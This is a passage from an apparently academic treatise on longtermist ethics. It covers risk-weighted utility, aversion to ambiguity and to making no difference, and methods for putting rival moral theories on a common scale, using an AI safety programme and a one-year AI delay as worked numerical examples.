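He considers four futures. In the best, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years, which is worth 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number live in misery for as long, which is worth −10¹⁹. A middling future is worth 10¹³, and extinction within a century is worth 10⁶. He gives the best future a probability of one in a million, the worst one in a billion, extinction one in a thousand, and the middling future the remaining probability.

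A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund or give to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew assumes that for every six extinctions the fund prevents, three lead to the best future, two to the middling one and one to the worst, because an attempt to secure a long happy future may secure only a long one. Expected utility favours the fund. He finds that the foundation ranks first and the fund last with any risk-aversion exponent above 1.5. On his figures, the same ranking holds above about 1.08, which is very mild aversion. A person with that exponent would give up a 50% chance of 100 units for 48 units for certain.

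The argument assumes that moral choice consists in applying the right theory of rational choice to impartial value, that risk-weighted utility is that theory, that people may use their own attitude to risk, and that the estimates are roughly right. Pettigrew considers changing what counts as valuable. Including animals and digital minds does little to avoid the conclusion, because it adds suffering to the worst future as well as happiness to the best. Counting art and science as good in themselves could avoid it, since a miserable future contains no equally bad opposite of them, but he finds such changes ad hoc. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

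The estimates are the weakest premise. They imply that only about one surviving future in a billion is miserable before the fund acts, yet a sixth of the extinctions it prevents are replaced by miserable futures. The safety programme only prevents extinction, so it is more natural to assume that the surviving futures keep their relative odds. Preventing extinction would then almost always lead to the middling future, and the programme would do good on Pettigrew's figures unless the exponent is above about 6,900.

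Mogensen examines a version of the model in which misery is a hundred times as likely and the middling future is worth a hundredth as much. In that version, preventing extinction does harm when the exponent exceeds about 1.4, even if the odds among surviving futures stay the same.

| Assumptions | Exponent above which preventing extinction does harm |
|---|---|
| Simple example, with a 90% chance of survival | 11.7 |
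| Pettigrew's figures, with a sixth of prevented extinctions ending in misery | 1.08 |
| Pettigrew's figures, with existing odds among surviving futures | About 6,900 |
| Mogensen's version, with existing odds among surviving futures | 1.4 |

A risk-averse total utilitarian has reason to support the programme if terrible futures are rare enough. But they have no good way to find out, because nobody can tell whether the chance of a billion years of misery is one in a billion or one in ten million.

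Mogensen also raises an objection based on our uncertainty about well-being elsewhere in the universe. Suppose we can add 2 units of well-being for certain or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. With the risk function p², the sure option scores 2 and the gamble 1.75. But if the universe already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and we score its total well-being, the gamble scores 5.57 and the sure option 5.4. Uncertainty about the background makes the total risky whichever option we choose, so the safe option loses much of its appeal.

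He applies this to human survival by crudely assuming a 20% chance that the rest of the universe contains vast happiness and a 20% chance that it contains vast suffering. With this background included, survival beats extinction even at an exponent of 21. Without it, survival loses once the exponent exceeds about 1.38. A very risk-averse person gives most weight to the cases where the universe is already miserable. In those cases, the best and worst human futures both rank near the bottom, so the weighting treats them almost alike. This result applies only to people who care about the total well-being of the whole universe. Someone who cares about what happens on Earth and to its descendants can reasonably leave the background out.

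### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose as if they did. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, who must either take a dangerous route to the summit or turn back. If she falls, everyone falls. Five of the climbers would take the risk and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people today are risk-averse, and future people may well be too, so everyone might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

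The idea comes from Buchak, whose own principle is stricter. She holds that when we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Mogensen argues that neither principle can support a conclusion about extinction. In his test case, the winning ticket out of 100 determines the well-being of Afryea and Beom-seok, who both give a probability p the weight p².

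| Winning ticket | Option A: Afryea, Beom-seok | Option B: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | 2.005, 0.005 | 2, 0 |
| 90 to 99 | 5.005, 2.005 | 2, 5 |
| 100 | 0.005, 2.005 | 2, 0 |

Afryea's score is 1.995 under option A and 2 under option B. Beom-seok's is 0.029 under A and 0.05 under B. Both prefer B, so respect for their attitudes to risk favours B. But A produces more total well-being whichever ticket wins. Respecting people's attitudes to risk can therefore mean choosing an option that is certain to be worse overall, which is inconsistent with a principle about producing good outcomes.

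The method that respects both people's wishes gives each person a risk-weighted score and then combines the scores. This doesn't work for future people who will exist only if humanity survives, because they have no level of well-being in the outcomes where they never exist, and so no risk-weighted score. We could instead add up the well-being of everyone who exists in each outcome and apply the risk weighting to the total, but that method chooses option A, against both people's wishes.

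One might reply that we can't be unfair to someone's attitude to risk if no score represents it, so future people's attitudes don't count. Only the attitudes of people alive today, who exist whatever we choose, would then matter. If they are risk-averse, respect for them favours protecting against a catastrophe that would kill them all. But Mogensen's objection doesn't affect Pettigrew's weaker argument, because a risk-averse person can still apply their own attitude to the future as a whole.

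### Aversion to making no difference

A donor may care less about how the world turns out than about how much their own money changes it. Such a donor would apply the risk weighting to the difference the money makes. The safety programme has a 99.9% chance of making no difference and a 0.1% chance of saving 8.2 billion lives. With p², the small chance gets a weight of one in a million, so the programme counts for 8,200 lives. If we add 820 billion future lives, it still counts for only about 828,000. Bed nets at $5,500 per life would almost certainly save 18 million people, if the price stayed the same for the whole $100 billion.

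This attitude guards only partly against fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of vast value outweighs any sure, modest good. The value has to be far larger than for a risk-neutral donor, but a large enough value still outweighs the sure good. The attitude also rules out many ordinary precautions. Even the US government, for which the programme's benefits are 48 times its cost, should reject the programme if it weights differences with an exponent above about 1.56.

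Rethink Priorities tested this attitude on real and hypothetical projects. One measure is the chance of saving 1,000 people that a donor would need before choosing that gamble over saving 10 people for certain. A risk-neutral donor needs a 1% chance. A donor who needs 3% would fund none of the existential-risk projects in the study. If the weighting is a power of the probability, needing 3% corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. At that exponent, the safety programme would still be worth more than five times its cost to the US government.

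The projects in the study do worse partly because they can backfire. A hypothetical version of the programme with a 0.2% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing it, perhaps by speeding up a race between developers, would still save 8.2 million lives in expectation. But a donor averse to making things worse would reject it if the exponent on probability were above about 1.1. With an exponent of 2, the donor would rate the programme as equivalent to causing 16 million deaths.

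The table gives some of Rethink Priorities' results as powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. "Long" effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years and "short" effects last 100 to 1,000. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared down each column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unknown probabilities |
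|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, long effects | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Existential risk, cautious, long effects | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Existential risk, risky, short effects | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Existential risk, cautious, short effects | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A risk-neutral donor who believes in long-term effects should fund the risky work on existential risk, and so should a donor averse to bad outcomes. A donor averse to making no difference should instead fund campaigns for hens, with malaria nets as the second choice. The campaigns' lead over nets relies on a high estimate of how much hens can suffer. With a much lower estimate, the study's author still expects the campaigns to do better than nets, but by less than a factor of ten. The model of bad outcomes also leaves out futures full of suffering,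 which Pettigrew's argument depends on.

In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities said their models' results change easily. One of them was struck that even modest risk aversion, with assumptions fairly generous to existential-risk work, moved most of the money to animals and sometimes to global health. That person still leaned towards maximising expected value in theory. Rethink Priorities plans to keep calculating expected value and to check the results against risk-weighted theories.

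A funder probably should not care so much about the difference it makes itself, because the people at risk have no reason to mind whose money saves them. Buchak points out that we can think of giving as something donors do individually or collectively, and a thousand grants that will each probably fail may together be very likely to achieve something.

One of Pettigrew's examples shows that risk-averse people who consider gambles one at a time can end up worse off for certain. Sheila, a birdwatcher, can see 49 new species for certain on Wednesday or go to a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. On Thursday she can again see 49 for certain, or go to a reserve where she will see 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. She will see 98 species if she plays safe twice, but 100 if she takes both gambles. Pettigrew replies that a risk-averse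 person who knows that both choices are coming will plan for them together and take both gambles. A funder that judges each grant only by the difference that grant makes can't plan for its grants together in this way.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Many people dislike acting on invented probabilities, such as the 0.1-point cut in risk assumed for the programme. To model this, Buchak uses a rule called α-maximin, which works out an option's expected value under every probability the decision-maker takes seriously and then mixes the lowest result with the highest:

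score = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

An α below 0.5 means aversion to ambiguity. If the programme might cut extinction risk by anything from 0 to 0.2 percentage points and α is 0.25, it counts as a cut of 0.05 points, or 4.1 million deaths prevented among people alive today. That is half the original figure, but the benefits to Americans are still 24 times the cost. The programme now costs about $24,000 per life saved, so nets look better than it by a wider margin than before.

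If the programme might also do harm, the verdict can reverse. When its effect ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 points, the average is still 0.1, but an α of 0.25 gives the programme a value of zero and a lower α gives it a negative value. Rethink Priorities' results show the same pattern, with cautious existential-risk projects keeping their value and risky ones becoming worse than doing nothing.

The analysis so far applies ambiguity aversion to the difference the programme makes. But the risk of extinction is unknown, and Buchak notes that a donation can reduce the ambiguity already in the world. Suppose the risk is somewhere between 5% and 15%, and the programme removes a hundredth of it, whatever its size. The programme then does the most good in the case that worries an ambiguity-averse person most. If α is 0.25 and we apply the rule to the state of the world with and without the programme, it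 counts as preventing 10.25 million deaths. If we apply the rule only to the difference made, it counts as preventing 6.15 million. A government responsible for its citizens' safety has good reason to use the first method, under which not knowing the size of the risk strengthens the case for the programme.

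## Putting rival theories on a common scale

The moral views differ on the one-year delay, so a person who is unsure which is right needs a way to combine their assessments. An obvious way is to average them, weighting each by the person's credence in that view, but this requires a common unit, which moral theories don't provide.

Greaves and Ord show the problem with their worlds A (four people at well-being 50) and B (sixteen people at 25). For someone with a credence of one half in each of the total and average views, the expected value of B minus that of A seems to be

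½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5

so B looks better. But the average view only ranks worlds and fixes how many times larger one difference in value is than another. Both stay the same if we multiply all its values by a million. World A is then worth 50 million and world B 25 million, and A wins easily. The answer changes as soon as one unit of average well-being counts for more than eight units of total well-being, and neither theory says what the rate should be.

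An intertheoretic comparison is a statement of how much is at stake on one theory relative to another. To see how much this comparison matters for the delay, suppose that AI medicine would have prevented every death during the extra year. The delay is then a net loss of 21 million lives on the narrow person-affecting view. The total view also counts the 4,100 million expected future lives, so on that view the delay is a net gain of 4,079 million. (If AI medicine were much less effective, both views would favour the delay and a common scale would be unnecessary.) Suppose also that the decision-maker has 60% credence in the person-affecting view and 40% in the total view.

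### Matching theories where they agree

The total view and the narrow person-affecting view agree about what makes a life go well and disagree only about whose lives count. Greaves and Ord therefore think a natural way to compare them is to give a unit of well-being for a living person the same value on both views.

If we count lives this way, the delay's expected value is 0.4 × 4,079 − 0.6 × 21, or about +1,619 million lives. The stakes are 194 times larger on the total view, so the delay has positive expected value unless credence in that view is below about 0.5%. A theory that settles the decision at such a low credence is said to swamp the others.

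Matching is harder when theories agree in more than one place. The total and average views agree about which changes are better when the number of people is fixed, but the conversion rate between their units depends on that number. If everyone in a world of four people gains one unit, the total rises by four and the average by one, so one unit of average well-being matches four units of total well-being. In a world of sixteen people, it matches sixteen. A wins if the rate is above eight, and B wins if it is below. B therefore wins if we match the theories at A's population of four, and A wins if we match them at B's population of sixteen.

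Suffering-focused views raise the same difficulty, because we can put them on a common scale with an optimistic view by matching the two on either happiness or suffering. That choice moved one of the thresholds for extinction from 19% to 96%.

MacAskill and colleagues think some theories, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism, have no shared unit. Suppose prioritarianism favours the worse off by valuing each life at the square root of its well-being. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 16 is then worth 16 units to a utilitarian and 4 to a prioritarian, a ratio of four to one. Raising it from 64 to 100 is worth 36 and 2, a ratio of eighteen to one. Neither ratio is a better basis than the other for putting the two theories on a common scale.

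The match between the total and person-affecting views is much more secure than these. A presentist who rejects it has to explain why a living person's death matters more under presentism than under the total view, when the total view counts that death in full.

### Giving each theory equal influence

Another approach scales theories using only the spread of the values they assign to the options. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, instead argue for equalising the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. To do this, we subtract each theory's mean from its values and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

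One proposed aim is to give theories with equal credence equal influence over decisions. Lockhart's rule, which gives every theory the same range between its best and worst options, fails to do this. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the first as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The theory against lying has this much influence because it puts almost every option at the very top or bottom of its range, while most options on the utilitarian theory are close together. Equalising the variance instead shrinks the range of the theory against lying and so reduces its influence.

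Their more formal argument measures a theory's influence by how far its values are from those of a theory on which all options are equally good. If we measure that distance in a straight line, giving theories equal influence means giving them equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to Lockhart's rule or to equalising the average gap from the median, so the argument narrows the choice of method but doesn't settle it.

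When there are only two options, all these methods give the same result. On each theory, the better option scores +1 and the worse one −1, however much is at stake. The delay therefore scores 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and launching on schedule scores +0.2. The procedure amounts to a vote weighted by credence, so launching on schedule ranks higher because the person-affecting view has 60% credence.

Adding an option can change the result. Suppose the government could also ban advanced AI for ten years. This would cut extinction risk by two percentage points, but 620 million people whom AI medicine would have saved would die. The last column of the table equalises the variance across all three options and uses launching on schedule as the baseline for each score.

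| Option | Person-affecting view (million lives) | Total view (million lives) | Combined score at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year delay | −21 | +4,079 | +0.18 |
| Ten-year ban | −456 | +15,944 | −0.36 |

Adding the ban to the options leads the government to choose the one-year delay, which it had rejected, even though it will not adopt the ban. On the person-affecting view, the ban is about 22 times as bad as the delay, so the delay looks like a minor loss by comparison. On the total view, the ban is only about four times as good as the delay, so the delay still looks like a substantial gain.

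This dependence on the menu also produces cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a person who divides her credence among three theories that rank options A, B and C. She has 40% credence in a theory that ranks them C, B, A from best to worst, 30% in one that ranks them A, C, B and 30% in one that ranks them B, A, C. If she considers two options at a time, she should choose B over A, C over B and A over C. If a government compared three policies this way, an official could get any of them adopted by choosing the order of the comparisons.

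Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by equalising each theory's average variance across all the decisions a person might face. This lets some decisions have higher stakes on one theory than on another. Suppose 1 decision in 100 has the same stakes as the one-year delay, and in the other 99 the stakes on both views equal the person-affecting view's stakes in the delay. The delay then wins if credence in the total view is above about 9%. If such high-stakes decisions are 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about 1%. As they become rarer still, the threshold approaches the 0.5% that we get by matching the two views on the well-being of living people.

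But nobody knows the right mix of decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting each decision by the probability the person would have given it before having any evidence. Few people could state those probabilities, and two people with the same moral credences might get different answers.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise the variance within each decision, partly because people can carry out that calculation. They accept that removing an option nobody would choose can change the result. In an election, this would encourage voters to misreport their preferences. That problem doesn't arise with moral theories, but whoever draws up the list of options could still influence the result. MacAskill and Ord worked on both the book and the article, which defend different versions of the method they helped invent.

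The menu also depends on how we count options. A ban by treaty and a ban by national law could count as one option or two, and counting them separately changes the variance. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a weight and splitting that weight when they split the option, but the weights still need a justification. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on this research reports that no method can avoid dependence on irrelevant options if it also respects unanimous rankings and stops any one theory from dictating the result, and describes the search for a principled method as, in a certain sense, a failure.

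Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects to the idea of equal influence because it ignores how much more is at stake on some theories than on others. He imagines someone evenly split between Peter Singer's view that we must give a great deal to people in need and Dudeism, a religion based on a film character who teaches people to take it easy. Baker thinks this person should put far more into helping others than into bowling, because helping is extremely important on Singer's view and bowling hardly matters on Dudeism.

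This is a serious objection to using the method on the delay. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising variance only when there is no fact about how two theories compare, but the total and person-affecting views appear to share a unit. Someone might still equalise their variance to stop the higher-stakes theory from swamping the other, a use that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider. The 60-to-40 vote against the delay would then reflect a policy of limiting the influence of high-stakes theories, and would not measure how much is at stake.

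### A scale independent of any theory

MacAskill and colleagues think many theories can be compared because there is a single scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of all of them. Baker explains that two theories can then have all the same rankings and reasons but differ in how much is at stake under each. If one theory's values are k times another's, the first is an amplification of the second.

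This explains how comparisons could be meaningful, but it doesn't supply the numbers. The total view and the person-affecting view each become a family of theories, and judging the delay requires a credence in every member of both. If the ordinary versions match on the well-being of living people, the delay wins as before. It loses if the 60% credence is in a version of the person-affecting view amplified by a factor of more than about 130.

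Even a small credence in an extreme amplification can change the result. Suppose we move one percentage point of the 60% to a person-affecting view amplified 10,000 times. That point contributes a loss of 2,100 million lives, more than the total view's contribution of 1,632 million, so the delay is now worse than no delay. If we also move one point of the 40% to a total view amplified 10,000 times, the delay becomes far better than no delay.

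Greaves and Ord call such theories "hysterical" and think it reasonable to give them very low credence. Baker doubts that we can dismiss them so easily. An amplified theory has the same implications as the original, explains them in the same way and is just as simple, so the usual reasons for preferring one moral theory to another don't apply. Low credence is also not enough, because if credence halves each time the amplification doubles, every level adds the same amount to the expected value and the sum grows without limit.

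A sensible way to avoid this is to treat both families alike. Someone with no reason to think the person-affecting view is more likely than the total view to come in an amplified form can spread credence over amplifications in the same way for both. As long as the sums are finite, the amplifications cancel out and the total view again has 194 times as much at stake. The universal scale then gives the same answer as matching for these two views. It helps much less with the total and average views, because it is unclear which versions count as the ordinary ones.

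### Rankings without numbers and absolute duties

Some moral theories rank options but give no measure of how much better one is than another. A virtue ethicist might think a one-year delay wiser than launching on schedule, and launching on schedule wiser than a ten-year ban, but deny that the gaps have sizes. MacAskill and colleagues score such theories with the Borda rule from voting theory, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it and subtracts one for each option ranked above it. The virtue ethicist's scores are 2 for the delay, 0 for launching on schedule and −2 for the ban.

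They don't use Borda scores for theories that assign numerical values to options, because the scores discard information about how much better one option is than another. An option worth 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 gets the same Borda score as one worth 1 if each ranks second out of three.

To combine theories that only rank options with theories that also assign them values, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest equalising the variance of the Borda scores with that of the other theories' values. Theories that share a unit keep it and are rescaled as a group. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view, 40% in the person-affecting view and 20% in a theory that ranks launching above the delay but assigns neither a value. The total view contributes 0.92 in favour of the delay, and the other two together contribute about 0.40 against it, almost all of it from the ranking. So the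 delay wins, although 60% of the person's credence is in theories that oppose it. If all 60% were in the theory that only ranks, the delay would lose.

A theory can therefore have more influence if its proponents don't say how much is at stake. A presentist who says the delay causes a net loss of 21 million lives has almost no effect on the result, while an equally confident critic who gives no number has a large effect. It is hard to see why withholding information should give a theory more influence.

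Absolute duties pose a different problem. If a theory forbids killing whatever the consequences, it is natural to score killing as infinitely bad. Even a tiny credence in that theory then outweighs every finite gain. Infinite scores can also make it impossible to rank the options. For example, one absolutist theory might forbid ever imposing a risk of death on people without their consent, which makes launching infinitely bad, while another might forbid ever blocking a patient from a cure, which makes the delay infinitely bad. With some credence in each, both options have an expected value of minus infinity.

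Baker considers number systems in which infinities can be added and subtracted like ordinary numbers. With these, the calculation gives an answer again, but the answer follows whichever absolutist theory has the greater credence, even if the credences are 0.2% and 0.1% and the person is 99.7% sure that both theories are wrong. A very large finite score has much the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view that permits a lie only if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views give saving a life the same value, she should not lie even to save billions of people.

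Equalising the variance is more useful here. In a choice between delaying and launching, an absolutist theory with 1% credence gets 1% of the total weight. This understates how much the choice matters to an absolutist, but a score that fully reflected it would outweigh every other theory. Deontologists who permit small risks of death avoid the problem, because their duties can have large but finite weights.

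### If no comparison exists

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to put rival theories on a common scale. John Broome argues that each theory measures the value of a population change in its own units, and that because most of these units can't be compared, expected value rarely helps with uncertainty about value. If he is right, the figure of 87.5 for worlds A and B is meaningless, and so is the claim that the answer changes at a rate of eight to one.

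His argument is convincing for the total and average views, where the rate depends on an arbitrary choice of population. It is less convincing for the total and person-affecting views, because someone can switch between them without changing their mind about how bad it is for a living person to die.

Someone who doubts that rival theories can be put on a common scale can still act where the theories agree, and both the person-affecting view and the total view imply that the safety programme does good. But if $100 billion could instead buy bed nets that save 18 million children, the nets are better on the person-affecting view and the programme is better on the total view, so this agreement doesn't settle how to spend the money.

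The sceptic can also treat equal variance or the Borda rule as a fair procedure for deciding, without claiming that it measures what is at stake. Bargaining between theories is another option, since it requires only that each theory rank the available deals and gambles. Greaves and Ord also mention a subjectivist view on which each person must choose a rate between theories, but many rates are reasonable, just as people with the same evidence may reasonably start from different probabilities. A government that adopts this view should publish its rate, since citizens with the same moral credences could have chosen another.

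### Reporting results on more than one scale

Since no single method works for every pair of theories, an analyst should show how far the recommendation depends on the scale:

1. List the options and credences, and give each theory's verdict in its own units. If the theories agree, stop there.
2. Match theories that clearly share a unit, say what the unit is, and calculate the expected value.
3. Equalise the variance over the options under consideration, then repeat the calculation with at least one realistic option added.
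4. Report theories that only rank options and theories with absolute duties separately, and say how the result changes when they are included.
5. For theories with numbers, give the rate between their units at which the recommendation changes.

For the one-year delay, the main results are as follows.

| Scale | Credence in the total view needed for the delay to beat launching | Verdict at 40% |
|---|---|---|
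| Matched on the well-being of living people | 0.5% | Delay |
| Equal variance, two options | 50% | Launch |
| Equal variance, with the ten-year ban added | 14% | Delay |
| Equal variance across many decisions, 1 in 100 with these stakes | 9% | Delay |
| Person-affecting view amplified 1,000 times | 84% | Launch |

At 40% credence in the total view, the recommendation turns against the delay when a life counts for about 130 times as much on the person-affecting view as on the total view. Someone with these credences who opposes the delay has to defend a ratio at least that high or explain why the size of the stakes should not matter.

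## Maximising expected choiceworthiness and the dominance of large stakes

When moral theories share a unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. For an option A, this is

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where C₁ is the decision-maker's credence in one moral theory, CW₁(A) is how strongly that theory favours A, and the sum runs over every theory in which they have some credence. A theory's influence therefore depends on how likely it is to be true and on how much is at stake if it is.

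### The analogy with insurance

People already reason this way when they are uncertain about facts. Greaves and Ord give the example of locking a bicycle outside an office. The chance of theft on any one day is probably below 5%, but turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bicycle. Similarly, someone who thinks the total view is probably false might still give up something to protect future people in case it is true.

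MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty doesn't need a different rule from factual uncertainty. They imagine that Sophie is certain she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If each kind of doubt called for its own rule, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

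One objection is that probabilities apply to events such as theft but not to moral theories, which are either necessarily true or necessarily false. But mathematical claims are also necessarily true or necessarily false, and someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

Another objection is that the rule is too demanding for people who give some credence to a very demanding theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection counts the same consideration twice, since a theory's implausible demands are already a reason to give it less credence. Their reply is weaker when the stakes are enormous, because lowering the credence may then not change the result.

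### How little credence favours the delay

If we count only people alive today, the one-year delay loses 21 million more lives than it saves, assuming AI medicine would have prevented every death that year. To break even, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.76 percentage points instead of 0.5.

The total view also counts future people, and there could be far more of them than the 820 billion assumed so far. Ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, would add up to 10¹⁶ lives over 100 million years. Half a percentage point of that is 50 trillion expected lives, compared with a net loss of 21 million among the living. The delay then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if credence in the total view is above about 4 in 10 million, so the rule would favour the delay even for someone 99.9999% sure that only the living count.

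Delay loses value on the total view too. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. In the example with 10¹⁶ lives, starting the future a year late and ending it on the same date loses about 100 million of them, far fewer than 50 trillion.

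The table shows how the threshold depends on the size of the future.

| Future lives if humanity survives | Expected future lives the delay saves | Credence in the total view needed to favour the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 82 billion | 410 million | 1 in 20 |
| 820 billion | 4.1 billion | 1 in 200 |
| 7 × 10¹³ (seven billion people a century for a million years) | 350 billion | 1 in 17,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 50 trillion | 1 in 2.4 million |
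| 10²³ (Bostrom's figure for biological humans living across the supercluster) | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 24 trillion |

The larger futures require a very low extinction risk. For humanity to last 100 million years on average, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century. If it stayed at 10% per century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, which gives the 82 billion lives in the first row. But a long future can matter even if it is unlikely. A 1-in-10,000 chance of 10¹⁶ lives adds a trillion expected lives to the 82 billion and lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.4%.

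People alive today might also have more at stake than an ordinary lifespan. Bostrom suggests that, with advanced technology, some of them could survive to enjoy billions of subjective years of life. He concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety. If reaching AI medicine were worth a thousand ordinary lives to each person, the net loss to the living from the delay would be 21 billion ordinary lives, and the threshold with 10¹⁶ future lives would rise to 0.04%. If future people had equally long lives, the threshold would fall back to 4 in 10 million.

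### Greaves and Ord's general result

Greaves and Ord show that the delay is one instance of a general pattern. They compare a safe option with a risky one that makes everyone alive today slightly better off but raises the chance that no later generation will exist. Suppose N living people each gain b units of well-being, the chance of extinction rises by p, and there would otherwise be n future people with an average well-being of w. On the narrow person-affecting view, the risky option is better by Nb. On the total view, the safe option is better by pnw − Nb. With credence t in the total view and the rest in the person-affecting view, the safe option wins if

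t > Nb / (pnw)

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches zero. So for any nonzero t, however small, the safe option wins if the future population is large enough.

Adding other rivals doesn't prevent this. On the average view, extra future people can move the overall average towards their own average wellbeing but never past it, so the amount at stake stops growing. Variable-value views also have a ceiling, because the value of extra people levels off. The total view has no ceiling, and in the limit of a large population it "overpowers" all of these views, whatever exchange rates we set between them.

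If someone splits their credence between the total and average views and maximises expected choiceworthiness, their choices move closer to the total view as populations grow, whereas variable-value views move closer to the average view. Adding a person at well-being 5 to four people at 50 raises the total by 5 and lowers the average by 9. Adding the same person to a thousand people at 50 still raises the total by 5 but lowers the average by only 0.045. If the two views have equal credence and their units count equally, the addition is bad in the small population and good in the large one.

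A result about limits matters in practice only if real populations are large enough. Greaves and Ord assume seven billion people a century for a million years, and suppose that people alive today could cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it saves 700 million in expectation. Its net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times its loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough for maximising expected choiceworthiness to favour it.

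The threshold is lower still for space settlement. They assume that people on Earth would give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. In return, humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, and each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. A credence of 1 in 100 million would then be enough to favour settlement. With only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, the required credence would be 2%.

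Both estimates compare the two views by assuming that they value the well-being of living people equally. Greaves and Ord warn that if we instead give theories equal influence, the details of the method determine whether the total view prevails.

Greaves and Ord also refine their treatment of critical-level views, whose stakes grow with population as the total view's do. Splitting credence among several of these views has the same effect as putting it all in one view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% in a critical level of 20 works like 50% credence in a critical level of 4. If future people's average welfare is 15, survival is good on this combined view. But if the credences are 10% and 40%, the combined level is 16, each future life counts as slightly bad, and a larger future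 weakens the case for the delay. Greaves and Ord expect future lives to be above any plausible combined level, though they accept that mediocre lives or a high level could reverse the conclusion.

### Whether the result counts against the rule

Some people will take these results as proof that the rule is wrong, and Greaves and Ord agree that such results sometimes refute a theory. If someone is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a tiny credence that it is extremely good shouldn't decide what they do. Greaves and Ord also discuss Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. Your credence in the promise is presumably above zero, so handing over the wallet has positive expected value if the reward is large enough.

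But they think choices about extinction are more like insurance. An honest inquirer should probably give the total and critical-level views at least 1% credence, far more than the mugger's claim deserves. The conclusion that we should avoid extinction isn't repugnant either, and at most it overrides mild preferences the other way.

The one-year delay fits this description less well. A presentist would object strongly to losing 21 million lives, and few insurance policies require a sacrifice that large. The comparison with insurance shows that a 1% credence can matter, but not that a sacrifice of any size is acceptable.

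The rule also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, even at very low credence in the total view. Suppose someone gives the total view 1% credence and the average view 99%, and counts their units equally. World A has four people at well-being 50. A world of 5,052 people at well-being 1 has a higher expected value, although the person is 99% sure that it is much worse. At lower credences in the total view, the second world has to be larger. If critical-level views also have some credence, the people in the second world must be slightly above the combined critical level.

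Greaves and Ord think this case is closer to the mugging and might be a good reason to revise the rule. They would look for a revision that affects only tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, since the mugging doesn't lead people to stop insuring their homes against ordinary risks. They also accept that someone might reasonably reject the rule altogether, and see no other way to stop the total view from outweighing its rivals in practice.

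### Why the rule is fanatical

In *Summary*, Harris illustrates fanaticism with a choice between two charities. A donor can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or on a project to run simulated brains, which would let valuable life continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but it has a higher expected value than the nets if its success would be valuable enough.

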